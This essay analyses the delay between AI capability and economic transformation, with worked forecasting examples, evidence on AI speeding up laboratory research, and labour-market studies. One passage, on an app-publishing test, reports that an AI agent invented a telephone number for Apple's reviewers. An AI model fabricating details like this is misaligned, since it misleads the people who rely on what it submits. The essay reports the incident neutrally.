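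AI should be able to greatly shorten the time firms take to find good uses for it, at least where they can judge the results quickly. French mill owners needed a generation to find a good design because they had to construct a building to test each one. An office can try a new workflow in weeks, and AI agents could test several versions on last year's cases in days. Some results will still take time, such as whether customers renew their contracts, and the experiment with startups at INSEAD suggests that giving firms AI tools is not enough to complete the search.

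**Writing and integrating software.** *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reports that American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records eventually cut their costs if they were in cities with many health IT specialists. Hospitals without such specialists nearby were still paying substantially more six years later, with little benefit. If AI can supply the missing expertise, places with few specialists have the most to gain.

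In April 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and 15 other researchers reported a test of an AI agent on a whole software project: building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. Publishing meant filling in forms, posting a privacy policy and passing a review. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where its login details were, so a person had to step in, and it invented a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, but the whole test cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking whether Apple had made a decision. This was one simple app with no old systems to connect to, so it is weak evidence about an organisation like a bank. It does show that technical work can become cheap while outside approval takes as long as before.

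AI will probably shorten the time it takes to train staff, but by less than its skill at explaining things would suggest. People need less training to use AI than they did for earlier software, because they can give it instructions in ordinary language and it can explain itself. It is harder to teach them to supervise work they no longer do, or to decide which tasks to delegate. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so neither new employees nor AI systems can look it up.

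**Regulation and liability.** Cowen gives the example of AI that produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs while the regulator approves drugs at the old rate, so approvals limit how many reach patients. AI can prepare an application faster, but it can't shorten a two-year trial or decide who pays when something goes wrong. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO. Governments can do more than AI to shorten such delays. Once farmers could plant modified cotton, it took about ten years to cover 80 per cent of the cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals. Much of the delay from regulation and liability therefore depends on policy, so forecasting it requires predicting what governments will do.

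**Trust.** A cautious user wants a record of success, and the rarer failures must be, the longer that record has to be. As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases pass without a failure, a user can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To establish a rate below one in 10,000, a hospital would need 30,000 cases without a failure, which would take nearly three years at 30 cases a day. A hundred such hospitals could do it in ten days by pooling their results. AI makes pooling easier because everyone can use an identical system. But a good record in one place may not hold in another, as the sepsis tool shows.

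Factory owners often had to wait for a new building before they could benefit fully from electric motors. Most office work can benefit from AI without a new building. Laboratories, warehouses and farms will need new equipment, and better AI models won't speed up some physical steps in construction, such as waiting for concrete to set. AI may eventually speed up the design and manufacture of machines, but owners will still have reason to keep old ones that work.

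The following figures are invented to illustrate how differently two organisations could fare. In both cases, the parts happen one after another, and AI cuts the time for the first three by 75%.

| Part of the delay before work is reorganised | Marketing agency (years) | Agency with AI's help | Hospital (years) | Hospital with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding uses | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
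| Writing and integrating software | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Training staff | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Regulation and liability | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical plant | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 2.5 | 18 | 12 |

The agency saves almost two thirds of the time and the hospital one third, so the hospital's delay goes from less than three times as long as the agency's to almost five times as long. In practice some parts would overlap, which would shorten the delays and could also reduce the benefit of AI. If the hospital wrote its software while it waited for approval, for instance, finishing the software early would save no time.

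Cowen points out that slow industries also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, because prices fall in faster industries as they become more productive. If AI spreads first where change is easy, a larger share of spending will go to health care, education and government. The delay could therefore be short in marketing or software, even if national productivity growth doesn't rise much for a long time.

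### AI that reorganises work itself

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might help reorganise the work itself by studying a company's records, proposing a new workflow, writing the software for it and then monitoring it for problems. It could make changes continuously instead of in one large project every few years. Second Thoughts raises the related possibility that AI will adapt to existing jobs, so that firms will not have to restructure them.

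So far, AI companies have relied on people for much of this work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their operations, much as the Detroit Edison Company once installed motors for manufacturers. A company whose product could reorganise a customer's work unaided would have little need to send anyone, so one sign that the delay is shrinking would be AI companies winning large customers without sending engineers.

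Even an excellent plan may face objections from the people it affects. Managers may lose staff or status, and a union or works council may have a right to object. AI could predict these objections and suggest compromises, but somebody with authority has to choose among them. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also say that many of these limits should stay in place, which makes their view partly a recommendation. Companies and governments could choose to give AI more authority, and competition might push them to.

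A new company designed with AI's help from the start could avoid the delay of reorganising, because it would have no old departments to persuade. It would still need licences, customers and a record of reliability, and even with very rapid growth it would take years to win a large share of an industry. New companies can expand faster in markets they can serve entirely through software than in those that require bank branches, hospital beds or lorries.

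In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies have usually transformed societies very gradually because of various frictions. But he argues that AI would probably bring unusually profound change if it eventually replaced human labour in most fields. The historical record becomes a less useful guide as AI takes over from people most of the work of adapting to new technology, and no earlier technology shows how quickly a firm could then change.

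### Falling prices and short-lived models

The price of AI has been falling much faster than the price of steam power did. By Crafts's figures, a horsepower of steam power in a Lancashire cotton mill cost £20.40 a year in 1830 and £4 a year in 1910. If the price of a given level of AI performance fell tenfold a year, it would take less than nine months to fall by the same proportion as the price of steam power did in those eighty years.

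Lower prices help most where AI is a large part of the cost. Suppose a law firm spends $20 on AI to review a contract and $400 on a lawyer to check the result. Making the AI free would cut the total by less than 5 per cent. Suppose the firm also wants AI to search 100,000 old contracts for a risky clause, with hardly any human checking. At $20 each this would cost $2 million, and few clients would pay for it. If the price fell tenfold a year, it would cost $20,000 after two years. Falling prices may therefore do more to make new uses affordable than to speed up the reorganisation of existing work. Firms' total AI bills may not fall, since firms often move to better models and give them longer tasks.

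Rapid improvement can also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who took up the internet in the 1990s often tried it at work or at a friend's house for years before buying a computer. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them. Each new model also makes users' past experience a weaker guide to reliability. For example, a hospital that needs three years of cases to trust a system will never collect them if it replaces the system every year and restarts the count.

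It can be rational for a firm to wait before reorganising. Suppose a redesign costs $1 million and would save $600,000 a year if built around today's models, or $1 million a year if built around next year's. Over five years, ignoring interest, the firm would gain $2 million after costs by redesigning now and $3 million by waiting a year.

| Choice | Total savings | Cost of redesigning | Net gain |
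|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign now and keep the result | $3.0m | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Redesign now and again in a year | $4.6m | $2.0m | $2.6m |
| Wait a year, then redesign | $4.0m | $1.0m | $3.0m |

If a firm expects AI models to improve enough over the next year, it does best to wait before redesigning its work, even if redesigning today would be profitable. If it expects models to improve as much again the following year, it may wait again. Fast progress in AI could therefore keep firms in the substitution phase for longer.

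Three things could make it worth starting now. A competitor might take the firm's customers while it waits. The first redesign might teach the firm enough to make the second one cheaper, and in this example a saving of more than $400,000 would justify starting now. The saving depends on how much of the work the firm can reuse when it changes models. Clean data, clear process descriptions and good quality tests should remain useful, but elaborate checks for one model's mistakes may not. Finally, AI might reduce the cost of redesigning. Once a redesign saves more in its first year than it costs, the firm gains nothing by waiting for next year's model, however good that model will be. If AI makes reorganising cheap for many firms at around the same time, a long period of waiting could end suddenly.

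## What the delay means for timelines of transformative AI

To date AI's economic effects, a forecaster has to estimate when AI will be capable of the work and how long the economy will then take to change. A marketing agency might need a few years and a hospital more than a decade, so it is best to do the sum separately for each part of the economy:

date of effect = date of capability + delay

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, similarly separates capability, deployment and societal transformation. It concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines comes from people forecasting different things. Some of the disagreement is real, since people who share definitions and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

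### Adding the delay to the capability date

AI has transformed an industry when firms have reorganised their work and output has risen as a result. Suppose AI can do nearly all the work in three groups of industries by 2030. The fast group produces 20 per cent of the economy's output and takes 2 years to transform, the middle group produces 50 per cent and takes 10 years, and the slow group produces 30 per cent and takes 25 years. AI would then have transformed 20 per cent of the economy by 2032, 70 per cent by 2040 and all of it by 2055.

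Three people could accept all these invented figures and still give dates 23 years apart for transformative AI, because one had a fifth of the economy in mind, another had half and the last had all of it. The table shows how the three dates move when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | A fifth of output transformed | Half of output transformed | All output transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
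| None | 2032 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Capability arrives in 2027 | 2029 | 2037 | 2052 |
| Fast group's delay halved | 2031 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Middle group's delay halved | 2032 | 2035 | 2055 |
| All delays halved | 2031 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Fast group produces 50%, middle group 20% | 2032 | 2032 | 2055 |
| Slow group produces 55%, middle group 25% | 2032 | 2055 | 2055 |

The date for half the economy matters most for transformative AI, and it is also the date most sensitive to how much output comes from fast and slow industries. Moving 30 per cent of output from the middle group to the fast one brings that date forward by eight years, while moving 25 per cent to the slow one puts it back by fifteen. A real economy has many more than three groups, so its dates would move less abruptly. But forecasters argue much more about when AI will be capable than about what share of output comes from industries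 that can change quickly.

Both terms of the sum are uncertain. If the errors in them are unrelated, then:

uncertainty of the effect date = √(uncertainty of the capability date² + uncertainty of the delay²)

Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 3 years for the capability date and 6 years for the delay. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the effect date is 6.7 years. Knowing the capability date exactly would reduce this only to 6 years, while halving the uncertainty about the delay would reduce it to 4.2. But the errors are probably related, because unexpectedly fast progress would bring the capability forward and might also shorten the delay, if AI helps firms to reorganise. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for the effect date rises to 7.9 years.

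A single date can also mislead when a forecaster has two different futures in mind. If they see a 60 per cent chance of a 5-year delay and a 40 per cent chance of a 30-year delay, their average is 15 years, which they think will not happen.

### Whether slow users hold back AI research

Adding the delay to the capability date assumes that the date does not depend on how quickly people adopt AI. Some forecasters think this is roughly right, because the users who matter most for AI progress are the AI laboratories. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, AI automates part of AI research, which produces better AI, which automates more of the research. Davidson measured the speed of this loop by the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his best guess was about three years.

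Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training a new system can take months. Forethought expects these obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent the acceleration, because better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training more efficient.

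The opposing view is that AI laboratories need the rest of the economy. They need revenue, or investors who expect revenue, to pay for computing power. If a laboratory spent $10 billion on computing this year and tripled that every year, it would need $270 billion three years from now, and investors would want to see customers well before then. Laboratories may also need data on how AI fails in real offices and hospitals, which they can collect only once it is in use there.

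Scientists outside the AI companies already report a related problem, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. They also reported the backlog and a strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. AI research has an advantage because many of its experiments run entirely on computers, but it can hit a similar bottleneck when ideas arrive faster than the available computing power can test them.

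*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports that some observers take the growing use of AI in AI research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In late 2026, three laboratories published evidence or let outsiders collect it, and the results are mixed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some components of that work with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to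 more computing power and organisational investment.

If the other 12 per cent of changes took no human time, and all changes had taken equally long before AI, programmers' output per hour would be about 14 per cent higher. This estimate excludes the time AI saved on the 88 per cent, which could be considerable. But programming is only one part of research, so a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without getting new models much sooner.

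A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). His remark and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If new ideas had become harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to 80 per cent of its old rate. AI that made research 25 per cent more productive would then have restored the old rate, so it would have been a major factor even though the trend looked steady. The report is better evidence on speed because it rests on a measurement, whereas an executive's remark in an interview could mean several things.

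The evidence from Anthropic favours the research loop. Researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

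Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

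Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be more remarkable than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her account, AI capability grows partly because laboratories use more computing power for training and partly because better algorithms get more out of it. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total:

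required speed-up in algorithms = (1 + *f*) ÷ *f*

Here *f* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If *f* was a half, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast, and if it was two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter about equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of each. On these assumptions, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. As they use up the easier ideas, they need a larger speed-up to maintain that pace, and she very roughly estimates it at 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

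A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the study by Wilmers and colleagues, in which Anthropic's employees couldn't keep up with their agents and spent more time in meetings. Staff are also poor judges of their own speed-up, and the agreement between 10 and 12 may be a coincidence. If researchers are not working ten times as fast, either the acceleration was smaller than METR thinks or AI caused less of it.

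Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress can't show that it compounds. Compounding requires each speed-up to produce another at least as large, and the loop could instead settle at a new, faster pace. According to Lorica, however, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

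OpenAI is more cautious about its own figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But it says overall progress will probably not keep pace with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. In a follow-up that November, agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that they failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a new test, InnovationEval, to ask the more demanding question of whether AI can yet automate AI research and development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen,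 2026) concludes from the early evidence that it cannot.

AI is probably speeding up research at one or more laboratories, though by an uncertain amount and without replacing the researchers. This counts against the claim that each advance has to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise, since most offices had not done so. Laboratories may still need customers, however. By 2026 the leading companies had very large revenues, mostly from people using AI for existing tasks. Revenue from this substitution phase may therefore fund the research even if the innovation phase, in which work is reorganised, is decades away.

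Faster research also changes the effect dates less than one might expect, because it shortens only the wait for the capability. In the worked example, that wait is about four years. If research went twice as fast from now on, the capability would arrive in 2028, and AI would have transformed 70 per cent of the economy by 2038 instead of 2040. Even if the capability arrived tomorrow, the economy would not reach that level until about 2036. The date would be much closer only if AI also shortened the delay by doing the reorganising itself.

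### What weak effects so far should change

People often treat AI's small effect on national productivity as evidence that it will never transform the economy. How strong this evidence is depends on how soon the effects ought to have appeared, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows by how much. For the claim that AI will transform the economy by 2060, it gives:

new probability = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

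Here *p* is the probability before looking at the evidence, *a* is the chance of seeing weak effects by now if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance of seeing them if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thinks weak effects by now are 95 per cent likely if it is false. If the claim is true and the delay is short, large effects should probably be visible already, so the chance of weak effects is only 30 per cent. If the claim is true and the delay is long, the chance of weak effects is 90 per cent. A forecaster who thinks short and long delays are equally likely uses the average, 60 per cent. The last column shows what forecasters with each of these views about the delay would have concluded from strong effects instead.

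| Assumed delay | Chance of weak effects by now if AI will transform the economy | Probability of transformation after seeing weak effects | Probability after seeing strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 24% | 93% |
| Long | 90% | 49% | 67% |
| Equal chance of either | 60% | 39% | 89% |

After seeing weak effects, someone sure of a short delay should halve the probability they give to transformative AI, while someone sure of a long delay should hardly change it. The forecaster who is unsure also learns about the delay. They initially gave a 25 per cent chance to a transformation after a short delay and the same to one after a long delay. The weak effects lower the chance of a transformation after a short delay to 10 per cent and raise the chance of one after a long delay to 29 per cent. Weak effects should therefore make people doubt a rapid transformation far more than an eventual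 one.

The figures are invented, and the 30 per cent is the most doubtful. It is based on the assumption that AI has been capable enough for long enough to have had large effects. Agents that can finish a day's work became common only in 2026, so their effects would not be visible yet even if the delay is only two or three years. A forecaster who raised the 30 per cent to 80 per cent for that reason would end at 46 per cent instead of 24. Firms' unrecorded spending on reorganisation may also hide some of the effects.

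Forecasters can use a long delay, like hidden investment, to explain away almost any disappointing year, so those who rely on it should also say when they expect the effects to appear. Someone who expects a 15-year delay after a capability that arrived in 2026 can dismiss weak effects in 2030, but should be much less confident if the effects are still weak in 2045.

### How published forecasts treat the delay

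Some of the best-known forecasts differ less over the delay than over what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains probably the most cited low estimate. Acemoglu put the share of tasks exposed to AI at about 20 per cent, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, within ten years. An average cost saving of 14.4 per cent on each automated task would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

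The estimate accounts for the delay through the 23 per cent figure, which came from a study of computer vision. But even if firms automated every exposed task at once, the same arithmetic would give a gain of only 2.9 per cent. The estimate is low mainly because it fixes the list of tasks and the saving on each at roughly what AI could do in 2023. It leaves out new products and reorganised work, which produced most of the gain from electric motors. It is therefore better read as an estimate for the substitution phase than as a forecast for AI in general.

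GATE, Epoch AI's model, starts from computing power instead. Investment buys more of it, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. This can produce explosive growth. The cost of computing power and the tasks that AI cannot yet do slow that growth, but the model has no separate period in which firms find out how to reorganise. GATE is therefore useful for asking how fast the economy could change if users were ready. A forecaster who wants a date from it should add a delay for reorganisation, without double-counting the frictions already in the model.

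Expert surveys seem to give a direct estimate of the delay. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when they expected two milestones. The median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, when machines outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues describe the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, AI researchers expect a delay of 69 years between capability and deployment.

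The gap between the survey's two dates mostly shows how much the answers depend on wording, so it is no evidence about how long firms take to reorganise. The instructions for both questions were to think about feasibility, not adoption. One question asked about tasks and the other about occupations, but machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should have been close.

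The answers were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first median moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. All these dates are for when a capability will exist, so people who quote them as dates for economic transformation are assuming no delay, usually without saying so.

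Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a rare forecast that assumes slow diffusion. The economy would be about 5 per cent larger after ten years than without AI, and about 22 per cent larger after forty. The ten-year gain is several times Acemoglu's figure, but growth at this rate would still be far from another Industrial Revolution.

### What past forecasts got wrong

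In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

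Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers in a survey with the results. The forecasters were basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. One of the latter tested simple computer use, where they expected a score of 60 per cent and AI reached 72.6 per cent. On Cybench, a test of hacking, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Errors in predicting capability therefore seem to grow quickly with the length of the forecast, and the largest were underestimates.

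Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters, who have good forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. This is evidence against a very long delay between a capability appearing and its first large-scale use.

An error in a revenue forecast is weaker evidence about the later parts of the delay. Suppose a forecaster expected a certain capability in 2027 and large revenue from it in 2028. If the capability came in 2025 and the revenue in 2026, the revenue forecast was two years too late, although the forecaster was right about the one-year delay. Testing whether forecasters misjudge the delay itself would require scoring both dates for the same person, which can't be done by comparing totals.

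Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it. A firm that buys a subscription to write the same letters as before adds as much to AI companies' revenue as one that spends the same amount on AI to rebuild a department. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so revenue could grow tenfold and still be small compared with the change that "transformative AI" describes.

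Todd's scoring therefore shows that forecasters were wrong about capability and revenue, but not whether they were also wrong about wider effects, because most of those forecasts have not yet come due. There is now good reason to forecast faster progress in capability, but much less reason to shorten every delay in proportion, particularly in industries where the pace depends on regulators, buildings or patients.

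### Signs to watch before GDP moves

Gross domestic product is a slow indicator because it averages fast and slow industries. If productivity grew 10 percentage points a year faster in industries that produce 2 per cent of output, national growth would rise by about 0.2 points. That would be too small to detect in quarterly figures, which statisticians may revise by more than a point. If those industries produced 20 per cent of output, growth would rise by about 2 points, which would be easy to see. Forecasters who wait for a rise that large will have missed most of the reorganising that led to it.

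It is better to look for separate signs of each part of the sum. The last column of the table lists figures that are easier to find but can rise without bringing the effect closer.

| Part of the sum | What to measure | Easier but misleading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in AI research | Share of research that AI completes without people, and time between equal advances | Lines of code written by AI |
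| Capability elsewhere | Projects lasting several weeks that AI finishes to a usable standard | Scores on short tests |
| Use | Share of working hours in which AI does a complete step | Number of people with an account |
| Reorganisation | Hours that staff spend redesigning work, and changes in job descriptions | Number of AI tools a firm has bought |
| Approval and trust | Decisions that regulators and insurers accept without a human signature | Number of trial projects |
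| Early effects | Prices and output per hour in the fastest industries | National GDP |

Sarma and colleagues suggest revising forecasts that assume a late arrival if AI can either complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and that outsiders can't reliably measure automation inside the laboratories. The redactions at Anthropic illustrate this difficulty. Until companies publish comparable figures, the most useful sign of a research loop may be the time between equal improvements in models from several laboratories, which outsiders can at least measure for released models.

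Both triggers concern capability, so they would justify moving the first term of the sum but not necessarily the second. Signs of a shorter delay will come from the users. If ordinary insurers or manufacturers began to rebuild departments in months, without engineers from the AI companies, a forecaster should shorten the delay for the middle group of industries. In the worked example, that group determines when AI will have transformed half the economy. For the slow group, a regulator's decision to let AI approve a treatment or sign off a building could matter more than any new model.

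## Jobs, institutions and social change in each phase

AI can affect workers long before its effects appear in national output. Suppose a translation agency starts using AI for first drafts. In the substitution phase, its translators correct drafts instead of writing them, and the agency may not replace people who leave. In the innovation phase, it might reorganise jobs so that one editor oversees several languages, and create new jobs, such as setting up live translation in hospitals. Customers may also start ordering translations of material they previously left untranslated.

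The change in demand largely determines whether the number of jobs rises or falls. With each term measured as a multiple of its old level:

employment = hours of work per page × number of pages

If AI halves the hours each page takes, the agency needs as many people as before only if customers order twice as many pages. If orders rise by 50%, it needs 25% fewer people, and if orders triple, it needs 50% more. Pay is harder to predict because it also depends on which tasks the translators keep.

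### Why automation raises pay in one job and lowers it in another

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that seemed equally likely to disappear when computers arrived about forty years ago. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled accounts, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. The last column of the table shows the change in wages multiplied by the change in employment.

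| Occupation | Wage | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and employers paid them more. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had needed training. The remaining work was mostly counting and moving goods, which many more people could do, and pay fell.

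Growth in online shopping probably explains some of the increase in the number of inventory clerks. But higher demand alone should have raised their pay, and their pay fell, which suggests that the job had become easier to enter.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in a job's task descriptions. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent, and employment tended to fall. This is a correlation over four decades, so it is better evidence about long-run pay than about what happens in the first few years.

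The direction can also reverse within one occupation. Software removed much of the thinking from warehouse work at Amazon. If robots now take over the lifting and packing, the remaining jobs may be fewer, but more technical and better paid. A worker who left when pay was falling would not benefit. Autor and Thompson stress that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones whose skills have lost their value.

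Institutions also affect who gains. If AI can diagnose complex illnesses, nurses could take on work that only doctors do now, which might raise nurses' pay and lower doctors'. Licensing rules would have to allow this, and doctors' associations have reason to oppose changing them.

For software, Autor and Thompson predict that AI will raise senior engineers' pay by taking over their routine coding. For junior engineers, writing code is the expert part of the job, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall and perhaps more people to enter the field. The first few years of data do not fit the prediction for juniors.

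### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent.

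Employers were hiring fewer young workers but not dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Autor and Thompson predicted almost the reverse for junior engineers, with lower pay and possibly more jobs. Employers may be slow to change pay, or their demand for beginners may have fallen faster than the work became easier to enter. The pay data also exclude bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. The most exposed occupations had already boomed during the pandemic and then fallen back. Employment of young workers in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, has dropped by about 30 percentage points since its peak in 2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain that way, because relative employment kept falling for more than three years after it had returned to its pre-boom level.

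Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 to 9 percentage points. This could be because graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it could equally be because AI is good at what universities teach. In a large government survey for 2024, the gap was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data for the same period.

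Employment of young workers has fallen most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work, and has not fallen in the same way where they use it more to augment their work. This pattern is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why interest rates or remote work would produce it.

### What Danish records can rule out

A study of occupations can't show whether the firms that hire fewer beginners are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

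People who used AI chatbots already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT was released. After its release, the two groups' earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated the average time saved at 3 per cent. The researchers would have detected a pay rise that matched this saving in full, but they could have missed a rise of 1 per cent.

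Users' work changed more than their pay. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on completely new tasks, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Many of these tasks involved checking AI's output or fitting it into existing work. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job on average. The earnings of those who moved had grown 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers'. Even if AI caused all of that difference, average pay among users would rise by only about half a per cent (0.04 × 12), too little for the study to detect.

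Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations also fell, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners, but it doesn't rule out other effects of AI. If every employer cut trainee posts by 5 per cent because it expected AI to do the work soon, employment would fall equally at both kinds of workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such wider effects were small, because the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady 20 per cent of all hours worked in Denmark. But their data end before AI agents became common, and a share of total hours is too broad to show what happened to people in their early twenties.

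Evidence from the neighbouring countries is mixed. In Sweden, data to June 2025 show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones at the same employers, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. Facius and Iacono, in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used a similar method on Norwegian records up to March 2025 and found no robust decline. AI was available in both countries, so it can't be the whole explanation. A reasonable reading is that AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some places, but nobody has yet measured the effect well.

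### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

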